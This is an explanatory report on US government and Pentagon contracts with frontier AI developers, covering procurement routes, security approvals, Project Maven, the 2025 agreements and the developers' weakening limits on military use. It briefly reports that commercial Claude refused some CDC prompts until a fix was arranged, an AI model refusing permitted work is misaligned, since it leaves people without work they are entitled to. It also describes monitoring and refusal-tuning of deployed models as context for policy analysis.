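# Government and defence contracts with frontier AI developers, and what they do to those developers' independence

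## What governments buy from AI developers, and what "independent" can mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Since 2024 they have become suppliers to governments, mainly the US government. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, that year. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) signed agreements with four developers, each worth up to $200 million, and the following month OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to supply federal agencies generally. In 2026 eight companies agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. France has a comparable agreement with Mistral, a French developer.

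Supporters and critics of these deals both argue about the developers' independence, but they often mean different things by it. They may mean that a company can afford to lose the government's business, that it can forbid certain uses of its model, or that the government itself is independent of the company. Which of these is at stake depends a good deal on what the government has bought and how.

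Much of the detail comes from two public documents. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal spending for Congress. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies. Official papers have called the Pentagon the Department of War since September 2025, so both names appear in quotations.

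### What changes hands

The simplest thing governments buy is access to a model that runs on computers operated by the developer or a cloud company. Staff type into a chat window, or an agency's software sends requests through a programming interface (an API). OpenAI offers federal agencies both, as ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform (OpenAI, 2026).

A government may also want a model tuned for its own work. Commercial models sometimes refuse requests, and a model that refuses anything to do with weapons or pathogens is of little use to people who work on them. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. Anthropic built separate models for military and intelligence customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these "refuse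 less when engaging with classified information" and also handle intelligence documents, relevant languages and cybersecurity data better.

Governments also buy engineers' time. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises "forward-deployed" engineers, who have security clearances and work alongside the customer, and safety researchers to support them. Officials who run some of the government's more sophisticated AI systems told GAO that the quality of a supplier's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms.

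Finally, an agency may buy a platform that contains a model. The company that builds the platform is called an integrator, and the best known is Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Scientific American reported that Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to "secret", and that this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. An analyst on such a platform uses Palantir's software and may never deal with Anthropic. The government also runs its own platforms: GenAI.mil for the military, and USAi, which gives civilian agencies access to several companies' models.

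GAO found that agencies mostly buy AI as a service that the supplier provides continuously, and less often as a finished product. This affects independence because a supplier that runs the service keeps some control over it. Claude on Pentagon systems is closer to a finished product, because the copy is static and Anthropic cannot alter it from outside. Updating it means training a new model and replacing the old one.

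### The contract routes

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets out how agencies plan a purchase, invite offers, choose a winner and oversee the work. An agency with an unusual need can write its own requirements and award a contract under these rules. This gives the agency the most say over the terms, including terms specific to AI, but the process is slow. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an award can take two years.

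The multiple-award schedule is quicker. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, keeps a catalogue of approved suppliers with pre-negotiated prices, and other agencies order from it. The catalogue covers anything from office furniture to medical equipment. GSA's OneGov programme, which began in April 2025, takes the same approach to AI, with GSA negotiating on behalf of all agencies. Buying this way is less flexible, however. Officials at the federal disaster agency told GAO that they met their deadline by using an existing contract, but could not require the supplier to test its product after the award.

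Other transaction agreements fall outside the ordinary acquisition rules. Congress allows the Pentagon to use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. They suit companies that do not usually sell to the government and that worry about their intellectual property, long waits or having to set up special accounting systems. The Pentagon used them for its four agreements of July 2025. GAO has warned that they may bring less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. That is a drawback when buying AI, which the public already finds hard to scrutinise.

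A developer can also sell through a reseller (OpenAI uses Carahsoft), a cloud company, or an integrator. Resale changes who has promised what to whom. The Pentagon reached Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms, and it was the partners that had agreed to Anthropic's conditions of use. A developer that sells this way depends on a middleman both for its sales and for passing on its rules.

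### Clearances, authorisations and classified networks

A company that wins a government contract still needs several separate approvals before its model can be used with government data. People often confuse these approvals with one another.

A facility security clearance allows a company to take part in classified work. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. The staff who do the work also need their own clearances.

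FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses whether a cloud service is secure enough for federal data, so that each agency does not have to start its own assessment from scratch. Each agency must still give its own authorisation to operate before it uses the service. FedRAMP used to call its approval an "authorization", which many people inside and outside government wrongly took to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk of using a product. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme now calls its approval a "certification" to end the confusion. It has also replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes, A to D.

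FedRAMP also has a faster track, 20x, and in August 2025 GSA gave priority to conversational AI products that were already on the multiple-award schedule (GSA, 2025). OpenAI obtained a Moderate authorisation through 20x in April 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November the search company Perplexity became the first to win certification under the full process in Class C, which is roughly the old Moderate level.

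The Pentagon adds its own scale of impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and level 7 covers highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The Pentagon bases level 6 on FedRAMP's High standard and adds further controls, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Levels 6 and 7 apply to classified networks, which are government computer systems cleared for secret information and cut off from the public internet.

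These approvals mainly address the risk that someone might steal the data, break into the system or tamper with it. They do not settle whether the government should use a model to pick targets or search through citizens' records. They also give the government, already the customer, the power to decide who may become a supplier. Eighteen months of vetting is presumably easier for a company with billions of dollars behind it than for a new one.

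### Three layers that can limit use

A developer that objects to some use of its model can act on that objection in three ways. Arguments about "guardrails" often fail to distinguish them.

The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. The model keeps that training wherever it is deployed, including on a network the developer cannot reach. But refusals are imprecise because the model can do little to check who is asking or why. A customer can also ask for a version that refuses less.

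Technical monitoring uses software outside the model to check requests and answers, and it may flag or block some of them. On commercial Claude, it can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it blocks nothing and only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. OpenAI says that under its own Pentagon agreement, the model runs only in the cloud and OpenAI operates and updates the "safety stack" around it, which includes classifiers (programs that sort requests by type). That description comes from OpenAI's public defence of a disputed deal, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

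The last layer is the usage policy, a list in the contract of things the customer may not do. The policy for Anthropic's Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court called it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the policy, so it would have had to learn of a breach some other way and then rely on the contract. An "any lawful use" clause removes even this layer, because it lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose, including those the developer's policy prohibits.

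The more a developer can do to enforce its limits on how a model is used, the more reason a military customer has to worry about what else the developer could do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic, warned of depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The court rejected the warning largely because Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is in place. For the same reason, Anthropic could only trust the customer to follow its policy.

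### Six senses of "independent"

The word covers at least six things, and they do not all belong to the same party.

- Financial independence means that the developer could lose the government's business and carry on. Anthropic feared that full exclusion would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its own Pentagon agreement, since defence contractors would have to drop it too.
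- Control over how the model is used is what the three layers are for. Google's classified agreement reportedly gives it no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", a phrase quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.
- Freedom to criticise the customer means that a supplier can object in public without punishment. The district court ruled in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for doing so. A month later a federal appeals court rejected the company's challenge in a related case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the protection is far from secure.
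- Openness to outside scrutiny means that legislators, auditors, researchers or journalists can find out what the model does in government hands. The Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, has no duty to publish a list of its AI uses, GAO notes.
- The buyer's freedom to change supplier is the government's independence from the developer. In announcing its classified agreements, the War Department promised a design that "prevents AI vendor lock".
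- National control of supply means that a state can count on the technology whatever foreign companies or governments decide. The same announcement refers to "the resilient American technology stack", and France's choice of Mistral follows similar reasoning.

More of one kind of independence can mean less of another. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told Anthropic's executives that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A buyer that can easily switch suppliers is in a strong position to refuse their conditions, so the competition that protects the government also weakens each developer's control over how its technology is used. National control can leave the government with fewer suppliers to choose from. It can also reduce a developer's revenue: Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked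 to the Chinese Communist Party. Asking whether a contract makes a developer "less independent" is therefore useful only if the question specifies which kind of independence.

Lock-in and capture are two ways that dependence can go wrong. Lock-in means that a buyer cannot change supplier without heavy cost or delay. It can come from data in a form no rival can use, staff who know only one system, or software built around one model. The White House budget office tells agencies to include contract terms that guard against lock-in, and to encourage offers that let them move data and models elsewhere. Capture is the steering of public decisions towards a private interest and away from the public one. It is harder to establish, since a company can win a contract or a favourable rule because it had the better product or argument. The state also has leverage to change what a developer does or says,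 because it is a buyer, a regulator and a grantor of clearances.

Four questions help to compare the cases:

1. Who decides the uses? The answer may lie in a usage policy, an "any lawful use" clause or software that one side controls.
2. Who can leave? This applies to both sides: what it would cost the government to replace the model, and what it would cost the developer to walk away.
3. Who can inspect? The developer, the agency's own testers, Congress, the courts and the public may each see something different, or nothing.
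4. Who else can compete? Rivals need a contract route, the right approvals and a price they can match.

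## Project Maven and the developers' earlier limits on military work

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first big effort to use AI in warfare, and it is still growing. It became famous in 2018, when Google left it after staff protests. People cite Google's exit as proof that a developer can leave military work, but also as proof that leaving achieves nothing. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on hundreds of interviews.

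### Drone video and the Google protest

In 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. That April Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, founded Project Maven with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). Maven's first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. It used computer vision, in which people label objects in a large set of images and a program learns from them to mark similar objects in new footage. The team started with 38 classes of object. Its chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, hoped that each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets "any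 time soon".

The team took the first version to Somalia, where it worked badly. It assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the special operators soon disconnected it. They gave it another chance after a contractor helped them tune it, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book.

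Cukor had wanted Google's research labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, but neither showed interest, so he settled for the company's cloud business. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Google Cloud's job was to write the vision algorithms and to build a "Google Earth for war", a digital map that would show what the algorithms had found.

Gizmodo reported Google's work on Project Maven in March 2018, and Google confirmed it to Vanian (2018) in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and at least a dozen quit, according to AI News (2019). In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Less than a week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to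 cause or directly facilitate injury" (quoted by the Center for Public Integrity).

Officials said at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson concludes that targeting was the intention, so the protesters' understanding of the project was more accurate than its public description. Even so, the pledge might not have ruled Maven out. A program that labels trucks for an analyst is at least one step away from injuring anyone, and Google could have argued that injuring people was not the program's principal purpose.

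### Who took up the work

Officials told the Center for Public Integrity that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to replace Google. The two halves of Google's job went to different companies.

Microsoft and Amazon worked on identifying objects in aerial footage. Microsoft started in 2019 and received $30 million, and Amazon started in 2020 and received $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* reports that both were subcontractors to ECS Federal, a government technology contractor.

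After Google's decision, Cukor, who had brought Palantir's software to Afghanistan in 2011, flew out to ask the company to build the map interface. Palantir hesitated because it also wanted to do the data analysis, but it developed a pilot over six months in competition with other firms. In September 2020 it won a contract worth up to $91.2 million. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He contests this, and as Manson understands it, no one ever upheld the accusation.

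Jack Poulson, the researcher who found the Microsoft and Amazon awards in public records, doubts the claim, common in news reports, that Palantir "took over" Maven from Google. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023), he points out that those records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon went on to do.

### The Maven Smart System today

Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform for intelligence, targeting and, increasingly, command. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Toh and Mullins (2026) note in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the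 platform also holds material from data brokers and the open web.

In a typical targeting task, a vision model finds a possible target in a live feed and puts a yellow box around it. The user selects it, and the system proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result. All of this happens in one piece of software, where it used to take eight or nine separate systems. Humans still make the final decision, but they do less of the work leading up to it. The system's developers described to Manson a decision cycle with six human steps. Software replaces the human at three of them, and the human only supervises at a fourth. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

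The language model sits in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects outside models to the data in the system. Analysts can use the platform to ask questions about a set of documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections or request possible courses of action. Claude was the first model used this way, and Toh and Mullins now list OpenAI's models among the system's tools as well. The language model speeds up the steps after targets are found in the video, but does not find them itself. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

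The government has reasons to want the system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official at a conference as saying that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the same conference that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. That figure measures activity, and Manson cautions that AI is not necessarily the reason for it.

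### Who owns the platform

The military pays for a licence to use Palantir's software. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product".

Army Contracting Command's redacted *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023) explains why the Army wanted to buy five months of licences without inviting competing offers. Palantir had won the 2020 development contract in a competition and built the system, at public expense, on top of its own commercial platform. Under that contract, the government "does not own any rights to code developed in performance", but it kept its own data and some rights over modified versions of the models, training data and code it had supplied.

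When the contract ended, the Army therefore needed licences that only Palantir could sell. The document says that building another such system would take several years, and that rival products would need "dozens, if not hundreds" of additional data connections. The Army may have overstated the difficulty, since an agency that wants to skip a competition has a reason to stress that a product is unique. Still, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan) reports that NATO later bought its own version in a sole-source deal too. The US Army also placed another sole-source order in January 2026, according to the contract database HigherGov (2026).

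A five-year Maven contract signed in May 2024 had a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised a year later to nearly $1.3 billion. In a March 2026 memo, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. He also raised the possibility of putting it at the centre of CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official as saying that if Palantir's software became the main command platform, "that would lock them in for a decade".

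This dependence on Palantir is separate from dependence on any model. Palantir says that its software works with many models, and the Pentagon has been trying to remove Claude from it since early 2026. If the Pentagon succeeds, analysts will still use the same platform, data connections and steps for approving a strike. To leave Palantir, the military would have to rebuild all of that, even if every model it uses stayed available, because it owns the data but not the software that lets analysts use the data together. Even fierce competition between model developers therefore does little to reduce the military's dependence on Palantir, and a developer that wants to reach Maven's users has to go through the company.

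Relying on Palantir also carries a different, older risk, which is that an indispensable supplier may raise prices or stop improving its product, as Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, argues in an interview with Manson (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). The Pentagon has little reason to fear that Palantir will forbid some use on principle, because the company is enthusiastic about military work. Others think a military that wants one joined-up system has to accept the risk of relying on one supplier. "Eventually you've just got to pick a horse and ride it," someone told Manson. The Pentagon avoided that choice in cloud computing, where it ended up with four suppliers, but nobody has yet shown that a platform like Maven can be divided in the same way.

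### How the developers' bans fell

While the Maven Smart System spread, the developers relaxed their own rules on military work. They did it in different ways.

OpenAI was the first of these developers to loosen its limits. Until January 2024, its usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and the examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version dropped "military and warfare" but still prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example. An army could now use OpenAI's models for work such as logistics or software, but not to design a missile. OpenAI said it wanted to permit national security work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

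Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions for particular customers. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published in June 2024, it said that selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". It still barred them from using Claude to design or use weapons or to carry out malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's later policy for its Pentagon work also dropped the ban on malicious cyber operations.

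Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, along with the rest of its list of applications it would not pursue. Its revised principles promise human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It is much harder to hold a company to this promise than to the earlier pledge, since anyone could have checked whether Google was making weapons. People can disagree about whether a given system meets a general standard of international law, and Google makes the first judgment itself.

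Manson attributes the change of mood partly to the war in Ukraine, where Maven proved useful, and partly to the rush to find uses for language models. Companies also accommodated objectors by letting them work in parts of the business without government contracts. Bateman observes that the limits at issue have become much narrower. Google's staff objected in 2018 to helping with killing at all, while Anthropic objected in 2026 to one method of killing.

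### What Google's exit changed

The Maven team kept using Google's software after Google left the project. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and that the team then continued using them with another company maintaining them. The protest had not ended this work, which that company stopped only when Apple bought it in early 2020. By then Microsoft was already working on the project.

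Google's exit did affect who built the interface, and therefore who owns it. But Google might well have kept the rights to its code too, leaving the Pentagon similarly dependent on a different company. The exit may also have delayed the military's work. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, warned in 2018 that without the best engineers the department would get "a far less capable product". After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, one member of the Maven team blamed the delay caused by Google's resistance. Both were defending the project and offered no way to check their claims.

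The protest prompted the Pentagon to campaign to win over engineers. An internal memo of June 2018 admitted that officials had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative", and the department asked an advisory board of technology executives and other experts to draft ethical principles for military AI. Maven also became harder to examine, because the programme became exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests soon after the controversy and its budget is classified. In *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased*, Poulson later reported that a $142 million Maven contract had vanished from public records.

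Leaving Maven worked for Google, which stayed out of the project and kept its weapons pledge for almost seven years, but the military mostly just changed suppliers. Cukor had said in 2017 that the Pentagon could build such a system only "with commercial partners alongside us", so a refusal by the whole industry might have mattered a great deal. Google's refusal mattered little because a dozen other companies were offering to step in.

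## The four Pentagon agreements of July 2025

Seven years after giving up Project Maven, Google was one of four frontier developers to sign AI agreements with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. The others were Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Until then the military had used Anthropic's Claude mostly through Palantir's platform, but the new agreements made the developers direct suppliers.

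The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 by merging several AI projects. OpenAI received its award on 16 June 2025, and the other three companies received theirs on 14 July, when the CDAO announced all four together (CDAO, 2025). The CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon did not specify which missions these would support (Albon, 2025).

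### Ceilings and real money

The $200 million ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement without changing it. The amount obligated is what the Pentagon has legally committed to spend. The company receives the money later, as it does the work.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 at signing to each of Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. It had obligated the same amount to OpenAI in June. (AIQ Phase is presumably xAI under another name, since CDAO announced only four awards and the other three went to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.) The four obligations total just under $8 million, or 1% of the agreements' combined ceiling of $800 million.

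The Pentagon may never pay much of the rest. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's one-year schedule with the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which have a huge advertised total over many years but guarantee only a small part of it. OpenAI's agreement has since come to closely resemble those contracts. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the database entry for the agreement, shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and added one dollar.

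OpenAI has other military income. In October 2025 Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, gave it a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" and obligated $3.5 million, according to HigherGov. The award drew little attention, though it committed more money than OpenAI's better-known Pentagon agreement.

The ceiling still matters because under it the Pentagon can expand the work a hundredfold without finding a new supplier or writing a new agreement. But none of these companies depended on the money, at least in the first year.

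### What "prototype" means, and what can follow

All four are other transaction agreements for prototypes. The legal meaning of "prototype" is much wider than a trial version of a machine. It covers pilots, proofs of concept, demonstrations and agile development (building software in short rounds and revising it as people use it), according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022*, an annotated copy of the law. The project must be directly relevant to making Pentagon staff more effective or to improving the department's systems.

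The Pentagon can use a prototype for real work. By March 2026 it was using Anthropic's technology under its pilot to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The legal category also affects who gets the next contract. The Pentagon must normally invite competing offers before a large purchase. But under § 4022 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (2023 edition), it can give the companies in a prototype project a "follow-on production" contract without a new competition if it originally chose them competitively and the prototype succeeds. If the production contract would cost more than $100 million, a senior official must state in writing that using this route is essential to national security and notify the defence committees in Congress.

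OpenAI expected to benefit from this. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement" (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). HigherGov lists the awards as competed, which is the main condition for skipping a later competition. It gives the number of bidders as "not applicable", so an outsider cannot tell how many rivals, if any, the four companies beat.

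There is a reasonable case for the rule, because a company that has spent two years adapting its product to the military has already shown what it can do, and a second competition would mostly add delay. The prospect of a production contract also gives companies a reason to accept a small prototype award. However, a competition for $2 million of work could decide who receives a hundred times as much, even though the best model of 2025 may be mediocre by 2027.

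So far the 2025 prototype awards have neither shut rivals out nor guaranteed their recipients a place in the next round. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, listed the companies in a letter to the department. Five of them (NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) had no part in the 2025 awards. Anthropic, which had received one, was not on the list.

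The Pentagon can also expand an agreement by amending it, which is simpler than awarding a production contract. In February 2026, it amended OpenAI's agreement to extend it to classified networks. Only the company that holds an agreement can sign an amendment, so rivals cannot bid.

### What the released documents show

For more than a year, the public knew little about the agreements beyond the announcements. In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published documents it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, which it brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, including paperwork from all four agreements and later amendments.

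*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". This wording could cover almost anything an army does, and gives little idea of what each company built.

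All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, under which the company and the Pentagon give each other data. Anthropic had promised in 2025 to exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback" and to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on military material. A developer in this position learns what the military needs and where its model fails, which competitors outside the programme cannot easily find out.

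It also raises the question of who owns a model that a company has tuned on government data. With Maven, the Army found that it had paid to develop software that only Palantir could license. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on how to secure the rights it needs to "use, maintain, repair, and upgrade" AI systems throughout their lives, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). The guidance came a month after the awards, so it could at best influence the amendments.

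OpenAI's amendments reveal more than any other part of the release. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon signed amendment P00003, which expanded the company's agreement. The released copy lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" as a deliverable. Mission models are models designed for national security. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same title, but the government blacked out all of its text.

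The February 27 amendment also covers OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers, who may go to "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in each region) and "theatre components". Engineers there would be close to the people planning operations, though the term "support" doesn't specify how close they would be to any particular strike.

The government also redacted all of the next section in the same amendment, "System Oversight". It might give OpenAI a say in how the military uses the model, or it might only set out how the Pentagon supervises its own staff. Biddle notes that the documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because OpenAI's section comes from an amendment for classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release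 Google's and xAI's agreements for those networks.

### A dispute over which text was final

The released text may not be what the parties signed. The released copy of P00003 defines mission models as having "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final agreement omits it.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson then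 said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since customers often propose terms that suppliers strike out, and the company's denial was specific. But neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon produced the final contract, which would have settled the matter. The other deliverables in P00003 are also uncertain because they come from the same disputed copy.

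### Goodfriend's reading and the replies

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, told Biddle that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together. She was most struck that engineers are "working in lockstep with the department of war" on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also argued that the companies' earlier contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military make their "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance less convincing.

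The released terms support her on closeness, some of which was already public. A few days before the June award, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, joined a new Army Reserve unit for technology executives. Her argument about the red lines is harder to assess, because the redactions make it impossible to tell whether "autonomous systems" means something like armed drones or a program that fills in purchase orders without help. CDAO was buying agentic software, which is autonomous in the second sense. But when CDAO listed "warfighting" uses for another AI programme in 2024, it included weapons development and "uncrewed and autonomous systems", so she has reason to suspect the more serious meaning.

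Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their agreements. OpenAI replied that its tools support legitimate national security work, and that its signed agreement forbids using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions.

That list is narrower than the limits OpenAI first described. In June 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that every use under the agreement had to follow the company's policies, which "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". That wording covers a human-operated missile, which a ban on autonomous weapons does not. If the later list is complete, OpenAI narrowed its limits considerably in about eight months, while the original agreement was still running.

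### What the companies announced

The companies' 2025 announcements were selective in different ways. OpenAI (2025) described a pilot to transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations" and gave examples such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. But the Pentagon's notice of the same award referred to "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The next day, a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed talent from companies like OpenAI to increase the force's "lethality".

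Anthropic stressed responsible deployment and its "strict usage policies" but did not list what they prohibited. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), was mostly about its chips, its cloud and a product for building AI agents, and mentioned no limits on use. xAI was in some ways the frankest of the four about what the government might want. According to GovConWire's *Elon Musk-backed xAI unveiled a suite of frontier AI products*, the company offered custom models for national security, engineers to install them and versions for classified settings.

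In June 2025, readers could tell by comparing OpenAI's post with the Pentagon's notice that the work went beyond administration. The lawsuit later disclosed the information-sharing terms that all four companies accepted and showed that OpenAI's engineers could be sent to regional commands.

### Control, exit and scrutiny

In 2025 the limits on use came mainly from the developers' own policies. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, sees a wider pattern in which contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies, rather than laws, increasingly set the rules for military AI. In the university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), she doubts that this "regulation by contract" is well suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's agreement illustrates one difficulty, since the parties agreed to two sets of changes within three weeks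 in February 2026 and did not have to publish either text or put it to a vote.

Any of the developers could have left without losing much guaranteed income, but would have given up a good position for later contracts. The Pentagon had four suppliers on similar terms, which should have made each of them easy to replace. Anthropic was still harder to replace for classified work, because in early March 2026 it was the only one of the four whose models were in use on classified systems. The government could also threaten to end the relationship for reasons unrelated to AI. During a public quarrel with Musk in the summer of 2025, Albon reports, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, though xAI still received its award.

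Without going to court, outsiders could learn very little beyond the public notices, which gave the recipients, the ceilings, the sums obligated, the expected dates and one sentence about the purpose. The spending records take some effort to find because these agreements fall outside the ordinary acquisition rules. Poulson notes in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that USASpending.gov, the government's most convenient public site for such records, publishes contracts made under those rules.

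Congress has somewhat better access. It has required reports on the Pentagon's use of prototype agreements, including who takes part, according to the U.S. Code's notes to § 4022. A committee can learn from such a report that OpenAI has an agreement, but the report need not include the usage limits. In July 2026 Warren complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

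Some secrecy is justified, since a list of exactly how the military uses AI would help its adversaries. But that does not seem to require withholding an entire section on oversight, or the final wording of a clause that both parties have already discussed with the press. As of September 2026, the government still had to give The Intercept the corrected OpenAI document and the other companies' records on classified networks.

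## Near-free AI for US civilian agencies, and the conditions attached

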